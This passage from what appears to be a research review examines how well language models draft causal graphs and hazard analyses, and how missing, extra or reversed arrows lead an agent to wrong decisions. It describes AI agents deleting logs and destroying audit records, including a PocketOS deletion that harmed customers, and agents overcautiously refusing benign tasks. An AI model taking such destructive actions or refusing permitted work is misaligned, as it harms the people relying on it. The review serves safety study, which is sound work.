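Language models do better when the method supplies more of the structure. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy when language models carried out individual tasks within analyses that engineers and researchers had built. In *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, describes a procedure in which engineers approve each stage and the model can look up safety documents. On a small manufacturing example, this procedure produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary chatbot did, but a less complete one than experts produced alone.

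Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, use software to make part of the analysis complete. The model first names the parts of a system that issue commands, and the commands themselves. For each command, the software then creates four blank entries, one for each way a command can be unsafe under STPA. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination of command and danger, much as asking about every pair prevents it from skipping a possible arrow. The software can't add a command that the model never named.

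With this tool, models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but the count is a poor measure of their quality. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites an earlier study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated.

Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool run STPA on itself and counted how many of their eight principles for governing such tools appeared in the result. Two Claude models together recovered all eight, while a weaker pair recovered three. This may mean that stronger models leave out less. But the researchers counted by keyword search, and the prompt apparently already contained the principles, so the test is much easier than finding an unknown hazard.

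#### Similar text, invalid scenarios

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a standard safety review for chemical plants. A team goes through the plant's diagram and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow in a pipe were too high or ran backwards. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave one diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, LLAMA and Gemini, and compared the results with an expert's worksheet.

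All four models scored above 86% (F1) for similarity to the expert's text, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid in meaning. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, so no model can have averaged more than about 13 valid ones. A scenario can presumably use the right vocabulary for a pump or valve and still describe something impossible. The models also proposed mostly procedural safeguards, such as instructions for staff, and neglected other kinds. An agent whose harm model has the same bias might plan to "be careful" with the logs when it could copy them first.

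Matching hazards by their wording can also lead to the opposite mistake of counting a hazard as missed when the model described it in other words. When Tetteh and colleagues compared lists from different models, a method based on shared words missed many matches that a method based on meaning found, with a difference of 43 to 61 percentage points.

*Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* compared language models' explanations of what caused past incidents in cancer radiotherapy with experts' analyses. Even the best model had a hallucination rate of 11%. Most of the hallucinations were minor details that the incident report didn't support, and they rarely changed the recommended actions. Hallucinations could be more common in forecasts, where the model has no written account of the incident to work from.

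### Whether more drafts help

An agent can write its harm model several times at little cost and combine the drafts. How well this works for a missing cause depends on how often single drafts contain it. If a variable appears in a share p of drafts, and the drafts are independent, the chance that k drafts all lack it is

(1 − p)^k

GPT-4o included gender in 10 of its 12 statin graphs. At that rate, only one in 216 sets of three drafts would omit it entirely. Combining the three graphs GPT-4o wrote for any one prompt would have included every item on the checklist except race.

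None of the 15 graphs included race, so combining them would not add it. The models might still include it occasionally. If race appeared in 18% of drafts, about one set of 15 in 20 would omit it entirely. But an agent is unlikely to write 15 harm models before a task such as cleaning a disk.

Combining o1's three drafts would restore neither race nor cholesterol, and their agreement would be misleading. A large overlap between two lists normally suggests that little is missing, and the number of fish in a lake can be estimated from two catches in the same way. Any two of o1's graphs contain the same five checklist items, so the formula gives a total of 5 × 5 ÷ 5 = 5, which wrongly implies that no items are missing. The estimate fails because the formula assumes independent samples, and drafts from the same model aren't independent.

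Repeated runs of a model can also miss the same arrows. Mathur and colleagues combined five runs of each model by including every arrow that appeared in any run, unless it would create a cycle. In the pregnancy graphs, no arrow from Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini or GPT-4o was dropped for creating a cycle, so the 7 to 15 arrows that these models lacked must have been missing from all five runs.

An omission that recurs under one prompt may disappear under another. Huntington-Klein and Murray put each question to GPT-4o and Claude ten times. Asked directly, each model gave the same answer all ten times for about two-thirds of the variables. When the researchers changed only the order of the multiple-choice options, GPT-4o switched from never calling a variable a confounder to always doing so, or the reverse, for 16.3% of the variables. Ten identical answers may therefore reflect the order of the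 options more than the model's knowledge of the variable. Changing the wording or the model should reveal more than repeating the same request. For instance, given the plain request, GPT-4o included cholesterol in all three of its graphs, while o1 never included it.

A second model can act as a critic. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude, with one model proposing causes of poor sleep and stress and the other checking them. The checker confirmed 10 of the 12 proposed links. It also listed possible confounders that were not in the dataset, including depression, income and whether people could adjust their working hours. This is some evidence that a critic can find missing variables, not just missing links between variables. The researchers had no data on these variables, so they could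 not add them to their network. An agent's harm model needs no dataset, so the agent could add such variables.

The same study compared the models' network with one drawn by people, but the comparison doesn't show which network left out more. The people had "limited knowledge" of the subject, and the models' prompt included links that a statistical method had already suggested. The study scored the networks by entropy, which measures how uncertain their predictions are. The models' network had slightly lower entropy on average (1.42 against 1.48), but a network with low entropy can still be wrong.

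The rule for combining drafts matters as much as their number. If each draft has a 20% chance of including a real but unusual danger, an agent that writes five drafts and keeps everything in them has a 67% chance of keeping the danger. If it keeps only what appears in at least three, the chance falls to about 6%. Singh and colleagues combined their models' runs by average weight and dropped arrows below a threshold, so some of the missing arrows from sex and education may have appeared in individual runs. However, an agent that keeps everything also keeps every spurious arrow.

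### Causes that the experts had missed

Experts' lists have gaps too, and models can fill some of them. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for new ways an automated radiotherapy planning system could fail. Human teams had already analysed the system twice, listing 68 possible failures for one type of treatment and later 290 for the wider process. Staff who knew the system then questioned four language models about it, and some staff supplied the user manual or steered the model towards particular risks.

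The models generated 190 possible failures. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant, removed 67 duplicates, and kept 79 that the earlier analyses did not contain. Three of these scored above the high-risk threshold, and all three involved unclear responsibility, such as each staff member assuming that someone else had checked the plan. Clinicians at two centres in South Africa found these risks plausible but said their own procedures made them less likely.

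The 79 new failures are less impressive than they look. The top-ranked one, a skipped quality check, closely resembles an item in the earlier analysis, though Nair and colleagues distinguish the two by their causes. The experts gave the new failures an average priority number of 36, while the models' own scores averaged 110. A new human team would probably have found new failures too, since each of the two antibiotic teams listed about 33 that the other had missed. The study doesn't report how many of the earlier failures the models found again, so it can't show what they left out.

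In a similar case from the life-support study, Gemini and the refined graph both linked low blood pressure directly to brain injury, while the experts' graph had only an indirect path. Mathur and colleagues think the direct link may be real.

People and models seem to overlook some of the same things. The experts at the workshop on online consultation forgot the patient's gender, as GPT-4o sometimes did. An important difference may be that models share more of their omissions with one another than people do. The two antibiotic teams' lists overlapped so little that the second team added a great deal, whereas all 15 statin graphs lacked race, and models from three companies left out links that the dementia experts thought important. If this pattern holds generally, a second person will usually contribute more missing causes than a second draft from the same model.

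That advantage depends on the person not having seen the model's draft first. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from a model's hazard analysis spends most of the time checking it and hesitates to add hazards the model did not mention. He estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort, though he did not measure this. The fault-tree experiments make the concern plausible, because people who saw a pruned tree gave too little weight to the missing branches. Siddique suggests that people and the model analyse the system separately and then merge their lists, or that people write their own list first and then ask the model what is missing from it.

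## Links that language models add or reverse, and how sure they are

A harm model can also contain arrows that don't belong or that point the wrong way. Kumar and colleagues tested for these errors in 12 open-weight language models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, using six published reference graphs. The graphs cover subjects such as lung disease, river ecology and coal gasifier failure, and none describes an agent's actions.

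For every ordered pair of variables, the researchers asked the model whether the first causes the second and how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They used five prompts. One gave only the names of the variables and their subject, and another added definitions. The other three added a request to reason step by step, five worked examples, or both. They asked about 2.5 million questions in all.

### More arrows than the reference has

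The models usually drew too many arrows. Recall exceeded precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph, which happens only when a draft has more arrows than the reference. The table shows average percentages for the seven small models (up to 14 billion parameters) and the five large ones (31 billion or more).

| Graph | Variables / arrows | Ordered pairs with an arrow | Precision, small / large | Recall, small / large |
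|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM | 7 / 8 | 19.0% | 41.5 / 60.8 | 70.7 / 83.0 |
| River Status | 15 / 25 | 11.9% | 19.8 / 21.6 | 59.2 / 59.7 |
| COVID | 20 / 26 | 6.8% | 26.1 / 41.2 | 44.3 / 54.5 |
| Coal Gasifier | 39 / 39 | 2.6% | 4.9 / 6.9 | 42.8 / 50.5 |
| Hepar2 | 70 / 123 | 2.5% | 6.2 / 8.6 | 54.6 / 59.3 |
| Munin1 | 186 / 273 | 0.8% | 1.8 / 1.8 | 46.8 / 48.0 |

Precision is low on the big graphs partly because few of the possible arrows are true. Random guessing on Munin1, a graph for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, would have a precision of 0.8%, so the language model's 1.8% is better than chance but too low for a useful draft of the graph.

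A draft can have far too many arrows and still lack many of the right ones. A model with the large models' average scores on Munin1 would find 131 of the 273 true arrows and add roughly 7,000 spurious ones. The model probably adds arrows where a connection sounds plausible, and misses them where the connection depends on specialist knowledge or the names are obscure. By structural Hamming distance, a graph with no arrows would have scored better than the large models' average on every graph except AsiaM.

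Larger models had a higher average F1 on five of the six graphs and showed no gain on the sixth, Munin1. The gain was substantial only on AsiaM (from 0.48 to 0.68) and COVID (from 0.28 to 0.40). Familiar subject matter also seems to help. The large models did better on COVID than on River Status, even though COVID is a larger graph and its variables have code-like names. An agent cleaning a disk may therefore model the effects of a delete command well but model one company's storage arrangement badly.

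Reasoning did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from drawing too many arrows. It found one of Munin1's 273 arrows when it had only the variables' names. When it had definitions and reasoned step by step, it found 228, but only 1.4% of the arrows it drew were correct, which means it drew about 16,000.

### Indirect and reversed links

Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs that should have had no arrow into three groups. The models wrongly predicted an arrow for 40.0% of indirect pairs, where the first variable affects the second only through others. They did the same for 36.0% of reversed pairs, where the true arrow runs the other way, and for 28.2% of the rest.

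The disk-space graph has 30 ordered pairs. Five are true arrows, five are their reversals, three are indirect links and 17 are none of these. At the rates above, a model would add 5 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.40 + 17 × 0.282 = 7.8 spurious arrows to a graph that should have five. This is only an illustration, because the pooled rates mostly reflect Munin1, which supplied 83% of the questions. However, indirect pairs had a higher error rate than the remaining pairs on all six graphs, and reversed pairs did on five.

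The wording of the questions explains some of the indirect errors. Kumar and colleagues say they ask about direct causes in every prompt, but in the printed prompts they ask whether A causes B. In three of them, they mention directness only when asking for a confidence score, and in the two that request reasoning, they don't mention it in the instructions. They don't list the other variables in the graph in any prompt, so even a perfect expert would say yes to the indirect pairs, as with any question about one pair at a time. The instructions in *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, are clearer because they specify that the other variables in the graph stay fixed.

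The worked examples may have increased these errors. Their two negative cases are unrelated pairs, such as height and intelligence, so the model never sees a related pair for which "no" is the correct answer. In one positive example, ultraviolet light "directly" causes skin cancer by damaging DNA, even though DNA damage is a mediator, which makes the link indirect. With the examples and reasoning together, models made high-confidence errors on 55.2% of indirect pairs, compared with 13.6% when they had only names.

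Wording is a much weaker explanation for the reversed pairs. But each direction was a separate question, so a model could answer yes to both, and some of these errors are two-way links rather than simple reversals.

### A choice between two directions

Kumar and colleagues ruled out two-way links by having four of the models choose one of three answers for each pair in four of the graphs: A directly causes B, B directly causes A, or neither. F1 rose for three of the models, but only Gemma 4 31B also came closer to the reference by structural Hamming distance. Llama 3.3 70B found 80% of the true arrows, up from 8%, but added so many false ones that its distance from the reference more than quadrupled.

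When a model correctly detected that two variables were directly linked, it seldom appeared to get the direction wrong. The error rate was zero on River Status and between 17% and 30% on Munin1. These rates make the models look better at judging direction than they are, because most of the true arrows ran from the variable named first to the one named second. On River Status all of them did, so a model that always chose "A causes B" would have made no direction errors.

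On Munin1, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 99% of the arrows that ran from the first variable in the question to the second, but none that ran the other way. It also drew an arrow for 91% of the pairs that should have had none. Gemma was more balanced, recovering 56% of the arrows that ran from first to second and 43% of those that ran the other way. To check whether an agent understands the direction of a link, a reviewer should therefore ask about it with the variables in both orders.

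### Why a connection looks like a direct cause

Language models learn about causes largely from text, and people rarely write whether one thing affects another directly or only through a third. For example, people write "smoking causes lung cancer", although there are many steps between the two.

*From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) studied two older models whose training text is public. The models judged a causal relation more accurately when the text stated it more often. One training collection contained "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. The models tended to be less confident in the true direction when reversed statements were relatively more common.

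These correlations could have other causes, since frequent relations may also be easier. The researchers therefore invented relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and trained a model on text that mentioned each relation up to 1,000 times. Accuracy rose with the number of mentions, and adding reversed or negated statements lowered the model's confidence. This experiment supports the idea that models partly repeat the causal claims they have read, but the researchers didn't use it to test whether models confuse direct and indirect causes.

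Context also changes the answers. For one set of true relations, GPT-4o's answer was yes for 87% without any context, 96% with a scenario that strengthened the relation and 35% with one that weakened it. Changing the answer is often reasonable, because rain may cause flooding in a badly drained city but not in a well-drained one. In a causal graph, though, it is usually better to add another variable. If the context includes a backup, the agent should add an arrow from the backup to the loss of the audit record and keep the arrow from the clean-up action.

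### Drafting the whole graph at once

An agent using Causal Influence Prompting drafts its diagram all at once, and this changes which error is more common. For *CausalGraphBench*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) collected 35 graphs, including the six that Kumar and colleagues later used, and had GPT-4o draw the smaller graphs both pair by pair and all at once. The table gives GPT-4o's errors per 100 arrows in the reference graphs, counting a reversed arrow as both extra and missing.

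| Graphs | Method | Extra arrows | Missing arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 variables | Pair by pair | 149 | 18 |
| Up to 10 variables | All at once | 26 | 39 |
| Up to 50 variables | All at once | 33 | 64 |
| All 35 graphs | All at once | 33 | 68 |

When GPT-4o drew the whole graph, it left out more arrows than it added, and larger graphs mainly increased the omissions. Kumar and colleagues' results therefore apply better to questioning a model about one link at a time than to an agent's first draft. Having GPT-4o review its own list and delete wrong arrows barely helped, cutting the extra arrows from 33 to 31 across all the graphs. Drawing everything at once still worked poorly, with about 100 errors per 100 true arrows on the full set, the same as a graph with no arrows would score.

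*Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026) also reports that the method used to build a graph strongly affects its shape. Tracing chains of events in a single pass gave the sparsest graphs but longer paths, while asking for a complete graph gave the shortest paths. Short paths are a concern in a harm model because they may skip mediators.

Babakov and Bugarín-Diz (2026), in *Decomposition Does Not Help*, found that language models made more errors when they built a big graph in parts. The researchers grouped variables with similar descriptions, had a model draw a small graph for each group, and then asked it for links between every two groups. With GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and GPT-OSS-120b, this method led to between 2.74 and 3.52 errors per variable, compared with between 1.57 and 1.71 when a single prompt asked for the whole graph.

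GLM-5's errors with a single prompt rose from 0.89 per variable on the smallest graphs to 2.81 on graphs with 80 or more variables. With one way of grouping the variables, they rose from 1.52 to 8.73. Babakov and Bugarín-Diz suggest that variables with similar meanings often don't affect each other, and that joining the groups adds further mistakes. An agent that modelled its files, its users and its backups separately might have the same trouble, since the danger in the disk-space graph comes from how the three interact.

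No published study appears to have repeated Kumar and colleagues' tests of error types and confidence on the frontier models of 2026. The clustering experiment is the closest, but it reports only total errors, and stronger models have appeared since. The six graphs in the table of precision and recall have between 1.0 and 1.8 arrows per variable. If they are typical of the benchmark, a graph with no arrows would have scored about as well as GPT-5.4 on total errors.

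### How much confidence is worth

In Kumar and colleagues' study, the models gave a confidence of at least 80 for most of their false "yes" answers: 80.8% of those on indirect pairs, 84.6% on reversed pairs and 78.4% on the remaining pairs. An agent that ignored every arrow with a confidence below 80 would therefore keep most of its spurious arrows.

The study compared stated confidence with three alternatives: the probability the model assigned to "yes" as opposed to "no", the share of the five prompts that produced the same answer, and the share of the models that gave the same answer. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

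| Source of confidence | Discrimination, small / large | Brier score, small / large |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between prompts | 0.661 / 0.772 | 0.176 / 0.127 |
| Agreement between models | 0.692 / 0.704 | 0.149 / 0.139 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.611 / 0.582 | 0.354 / 0.346 |
| Stated confidence | 0.358 / 0.448 | 0.364 / 0.320 |

Agreement did best. Keeping only the arrows that at least four of the five prompts supported raised the large models' precision from 25% to 33%. No difference between methods was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons, and none could have been with only six graphs, because the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 2⁶ = 0.031, which the correction raises to 0.1875. Both kinds of agreement beat stated confidence on all six graphs and on every measure of calibration, which is better evidence than "not significant" suggests.

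Stated confidence scored worse than a coin toss, partly because of how the prompts were worded. Three of them have the model rate its confidence that A directly causes B, rather than its confidence in its answer. A model that is sure there is no link could properly reply "No, 5%", which the scoring treats as a "no" with hardly any confidence. On Munin1, Qwen3-32B's calibration error (where 0 is perfect) was 0.85 when it had only names and had to rate its confidence in the link, and 0.12 with a reasoning prompt that simply requested "confidence".

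When a model wrongly answers "yes", its confidence in the answer is also its confidence in the link, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the finding that models are very sure of their spurious links. It is less clear whether they are even surer of their correct links, because Kumar and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for those.

### Graphs the models have seen before

A model can score well on a famous graph because it has memorized it. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the name of a well-known graph and parts of its contents, and asked for the rest. Given only the name, GPT-4 reproduced every variable and arrow of a small graph about cancer. The researchers also collected four graphs published after the models' training data ended. An LLM-based method had an F1 of 0.93 on Asia,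 a classic graph about lung disease, but 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease.

Memorization may not explain the whole gap. The Alzheimer's graph contains the arrows that at least two of five experts drew, and those experts disagreed substantially, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the minority. But Babakov and colleagues found a similar gap in their benchmark. On graphs with up to ten variables, GPT-4o made 0.06 errors per arrow when there were signs it had seen the graph, and 0.80 when there were none.

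Newer models seem to have memorized more of the published graphs. GPT-4o could list nearly all the variables of ALARM, the patient-monitoring network, but made about 66 errors when reproducing its 46 arrows. In Babakov and Bugarín-Diz's test, GPT-5.4 made about 15. It also reproduced two smaller graphs perfectly, and the researchers then excluded those two. They kept ALARM and the COVID graph, even though GPT-5.4 made only about four errors when reproducing the COVID graph from memory, so their discouraging averages may still slightly overstate how well the models do.

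Other checks have found less memorization. Tench and Demeester asked GPT-5 nano to recite several networks, and it reproduced Asia almost perfectly but the others barely or not at all. Kumar and colleagues found signs of familiarity only with AsiaM, a version of Asia. Memory may therefore explain part of the large models' gain on AsiaM, but it probably doesn't explain the errors on the other five graphs.

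*DMCD* (2026) reports no evidence that memorisation drove its method's results, after tests that included asking the model to complete sentences from the source papers. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, partly because scores on some networks changed little when the researchers shuffled the order of the variables. Neither test rules out memorisation, because a model may have memorised a graph without the prose around it, and it can use familiar variable names in any order. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) more cautiously reports results for Sachs, a well-known graph, separately from its main results.

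Remembering a correct graph would help an agent if its task matched that graph. Textbooks don't describe the details of a company's own systems, such as where PocketOS kept its backups, so scores on unfamiliar graphs are a better guide to how an agent will do on those systems.

### How strong each effect is

An agent also needs to know how strong each effect is. A spurious arrow would do little damage if the model gave it a strength near zero, and a real danger may not justify refusing if it is very unlikely.

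Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, tested whether models can supply strengths when the arrows are already right. They used seven published graphs with 4 to 13 variables. For each variable, the model saw its direct causes, with units and the range of possible values, and had to write an equation such as

free space = a + b × logs deleted

where b is the strength of the effect. The researchers compared these strengths with the published ones, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B 25 times on each graph.

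Gemini was generally the best at ranking the causes of a variable by strength, but inconsistent. On a graph about food security, its ranking score averaged 0.5, while both Llama models scored zero. Gemini and the larger Llama also gave different strengths from run to run at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to make a model repeat itself. Stable estimates weren't necessarily good ones, since the smallest model repeated itself almost exactly but was usually less accurate.

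Judging by Yamaoka and colleagues' distance scores, Gemini and the larger Llama got the sign of one effect wrong in practically every run on the food-security graph, treating a cause that raises its effect as one that lowers it, or the reverse. When a variable has a single cause, their scaling sets that cause's strength to +1 or −1, so a wrong sign adds exactly 4 to the squared distance, and the scores differ by almost exactly that amount. The published strengths may themselves be unusual, since they come from particular datasets. But in a harm model, a wrong sign on the arrow from "backup exists" would make a backup look like a danger to the audit record.

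The researchers then added one false arrow at a time to a graph about household spending. The models had trouble giving these arrows strengths at or near zero, and their estimates moved further from the published values. Gemini's scaled distance from those values rose from 1.00 to between 1.24 and 1.99, depending on the arrow. Some of that rise is automatic, because any nonzero strength on a false arrow counts as an error. Still, once a false arrow is in the graph, a model apparently can't be relied on to correct for it by estimating a negligible effect.

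These equations describe quantities that rise and fall smoothly, such as prices or concentrations. An agent's harm model mostly needs probabilities, such as the chance that deleting the logs destroys the only copy of the audit record, and the experiment didn't test those.

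## How an error in the graph becomes a wrong decision

A wrong arrow in the graph causes harm only if it changes the agent's action, and that depends on the stakes as well as the graph. The disk-cleaning example is small enough to work through in full.

### The decision rule

An agent should take an action if its benefit exceeds the cost of the harm multiplied by the probability of harm that the action adds:

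benefit > cost of harm × [P(harm | do(action)) − P(harm | do(nothing))]

The action's value is the left side minus the right side. If several actions pass the test, the agent should take the one with the highest value. The rule counts only the probability of harm that the action adds, because some harm happens whatever the agent does. For example, a disk failure can destroy the audit record. An agent that counted such losses against its own actions would refuse harmless work.

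Suppose, using invented figures, that deleting the logs is worth 1.0 to the company and compressing them is worth 0.8, because compression is slower. Declining is worth 0. Losing the audit record subtracts 20 from the value of any action, and for simplicity, every loss counts as harm. A backup exists with probability 0.8. If the agent deletes the logs and there is no backup, the record is lost with probability 0.46. In every other case, the probability of loss is 0.01.

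For deletion, the probability of losing the record is 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.10, which is 0.09 more than if the agent did nothing.

| Option | Benefit | Added probability of harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 − 20 × 0.09 = −0.8 |
| Compress | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compressing is the right choice. An agent using Causal Influence Prompting would not do this calculation, because its diagram contains no numbers. The calculation shows what an agent would choose if it believed its diagram and reasoned perfectly from it.

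An agent with the correct graph can still make the wrong choice if its probabilities are wrong. Deleting the logs is better than compressing them only if it adds less than 0.2 ÷ 20 = 0.01 to the probability of harm. The agent will therefore delete them if it puts the probability that a backup exists above about 0.978, when the true figure is 0.8. It will also delete them if it takes its probabilities from deletions by administrators who always looked for a backup first, because only 1% of those deletions lost the record.

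### Four drafts and what they cost

The four flawed drafts of the disk-space graph are each one edit from the truth, but they lead to three different choices.

Draft A has no arrow from the clean-up action to the loss of the record, and draft C has that arrow reversed. Choosing the action removes the reversed arrow in draft C, because that arrow points into the action. Neither draft then has a path from deletion to harm, so an agent using either one values deletion at 1.0 and deletes the logs. The true value of deletion is −0.8, which is 1.6 worse than compressing.

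Draft B has a spurious arrow from free space to harm. Suppose the agent therefore adds 0.09 to the probability of harm for every action that frees space. Compressing now seems to be worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 and deleting −0.8, so the agent declines both and misses the 0.8 that compressing would have earned.

Draft D lacks the arrow from the backup to the loss of the record. If the draft still gives deletion the correct average risk, the agent compresses the logs, which is right as long as it can't check for a backup. If it can check, an agent with the correct graph would delete the logs when it found a backup and compress them otherwise, for an average value of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. An agent with draft D compresses them either way, because its graph doesn't link the backup to the record, and so averages 0.8, which is 0.16 less.

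| Draft | Choice | Loss if the agent can't check for a backup | Loss if checking is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no arrow from action to record lost | Delete | 1.6 | 1.76 |
| B: extra arrow from free space to harm | Decline | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| C: arrow from action to record lost reversed | Delete | 1.6 | 1.76 |
| D: no arrow from backup to record lost | Compress | 0 | 0.16 |

Drafts A and D have the same graph scores, but draft A leads to a loss of 1.6, ten times the 0.16 forgone with draft D. The gap is slightly wider if both agents are free to check.

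When the agent can't check, draft A's loss grows with the size of the harm. It is 0.09 times the harm, minus 0.2. If the harm from losing the record were 200 instead of 20, draft A would lose 17.8. If the harm were less than about 2.2, deleting would be the right choice and the missing arrow would do no damage. Draft B can never lose more than 0.8 in this case, however large the harm, because the refused work was worth only 0.8.

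That is a reason to worry more about missing arrows when the possible harm is severe, but how often each error happens also matters. At a harm cost of 20, errors like draft B's would do more total damage than errors like draft A's if they happened more than twice as often. Agents with diagrams did refuse some benign tasks in tests, and language models asked about one pair of variables at a time add far more arrows than they miss.

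A spurious arrow can even cause an unsafe error. Suppose the company loses 2 if the job is left unfinished, so declining is worth −2 instead of 0. The agent with draft B still thinks that deleting is worth −0.8 and compressing −1.0. Declining is now the worst option, so the agent deletes the logs. The spurious arrow has made compressing, which is safe, look as dangerous as deleting, so the agent chooses deleting for its larger benefit. A reviewer who accepts every doubtful warning "to be safe" could cause this error.

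A missing arrow can make an agent too passive rather than reckless. If a draft graph lacked the arrow from the clean-up action to free space, the agent would predict no benefit from cleaning up and would leave the disk full.

Trial runs may not expose an error like draft A's. Each deletion has a 10% chance of losing the record, so ten independent deletions would all go well about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In such a run, every deletion would look better than compressing.

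### Long paths to harm

A warning can reach the agent through a chain of causes only if the draft includes every arrow in the chain. If the draft includes each true arrow with probability r, and misses are independent, it includes a full path of k arrows with probability rᵏ.

| Recall | Two arrows | Three arrows | Five arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.216 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
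| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The path from deletion to harm in the disk-space graph has two arrows. At PocketOS, the path had at least three, running from the deletion through the backups and the bookings to the rental firms' customers. At a recall of 0.6, a draft would contain a whole three-arrow path only about one time in five. That recall is realistic for an older model, since GPT-4o found 61% of the arrows when it drew graphs of up to ten variables all at once. Across all 35 graphs in the same benchmark, it found 32%. At that rate, a draft would contain the whole three-arrow path about 3% of the time.

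Misses are probably not independent, so these figures are too pessimistic for some cases. A model may include all of an accident's causal chain or none of it, depending on whether its training data covered that type of accident. In the extreme case, if the arrows of a path are always present or absent together, a three-arrow path appears in full with probability 0.6, the same as a single arrow. But if the model omits a variable, the graph loses every path through it.

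The warning can also survive if the draft contains a shortcut, a false arrow that skips intermediate steps. When Kumar and colleagues asked models about pairs of variables, the models drew an arrow for 40% of the pairs that were linked only indirectly. If a draft had a 0.4 chance of containing a direct arrow from the action to the harm and a 0.216 chance of containing the true path, some warning would survive with probability 1 − 0.784 × 0.6 = 0.53. Counting shortcuts that skip only one of the two intermediate steps raises this to 0.70. These figures again assume independence, and a model that draws the whole graph at once adds fewer arrows, so shortcuts would preserve fewer warnings.

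A shortcut is a poor substitute for the path because it doesn't show that compression is safe. An agent that relies on the shortcut gives both actions the same risk, so it declines. This overcautious error carries a loss of 0.8, compared with 1.6 for the unsafe error it replaces. Graders who mark the shortcut arrow as simply wrong overlook this reduction in loss.

### A car that can't tell its options apart

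Avilés, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Structure Learning Assumptions Shape Counterfactual Safety*, tested what happens when a decision-maker relies on a flawed causal graph. The study used algorithms that learned graphs from data, and no language models, but the graphs had errors like those in drafts A and C.

The experiment simulated a self-driving car on a two-lane road. Seven yes-or-no variables recorded which lane the car was in and whether other vehicles occupied six positions around it. The car could take six actions: change to the left or right lane, cruise at full speed, keep its distance, or swerve left or right within the lane while slowing down. This gives 2⁷ × 6 = 768 combinations of situation and action. The researchers labelled 288 of them as potential collisions, all involving cruising or changing lanes.

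For each combination, the researchers removed all data about that situation and had each algorithm learn a graph from the rest. In the resulting model, they assumed that the car's current action was about to cause a crash and estimated how likely a crash would have been under each of the six actions. They counted every action with the lowest probability as a recommendation, including ties.

The researchers compared four ways of learning the graph. Two used hill climbing, which changes one arrow at a time for as long as a score improves. One of these ran without restrictions, and the other could not use arrows from a list of implausible ones. A third method, MMPC, uses statistical tests to decide which variables may be connected, then applies hill climbing. The fourth, PC-Stable, starts with every pair of variables connected, removes links that fail statistical tests, and then works out the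 directions of the rest. The table shows how many recommendations were unsafe when the algorithms learned from 1%, 50% and 100% of the data.

| Method | 1% of data | 50% of data | 100% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing with barred arrows | 0 of 1,661 | 0 of 1,731 | 0 of 1,784 |
| Hill climbing, unrestricted | 0 of 844 | 0 of 953 | 0 of 1,253 |
| MMPC, then hill climbing | 280 of 883 | 2,208 of 4,608 | 2,208 of 4,608 |
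| PC-Stable | 107 of 1,091 | 37 of 1,839 | 37 of 1,961 |

With half or all of the data, MMPC's models recommended all six actions in all 768 cases. The collision variable had no arrows to or from it, so no action could affect it in the model. The input specified that a crash was coming, so the model gave every alternative a crash probability of 1. PC-Stable made an equivalent mistake when it drew the arrow from the collision to the action. Choosing an action erases that arrow, so all six options tie again. This happened in 37 cases with 1% of the data and in 12 cases with more data. All of PC-Stable's unsafe recommendations came from six-way ties.

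The figure of 2,208 slightly overstates the danger. If every action ties in every case, 6 × 288 = 1,728 recommendations should match a collision label. The extra 480 equals the number of cases where the car's current action was labeled safe. Avilés and colleagues apparently also counted repeating the current action as unsafe, because the question assumed that it would cause a crash. Going by the labels alone, a car that picked at random among tied actions would choose an unsafe one 37.5% of the time, the same as a car with no model.

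When all of its options appear equally safe, an agent cleaning a disk has good reason to choose the most useful one rather than pick at random, and in the disk-space example that is deletion. A path missing from the graph could therefore do more damage there than it did in the car, where the dangerous actions were no more useful than the safe ones.

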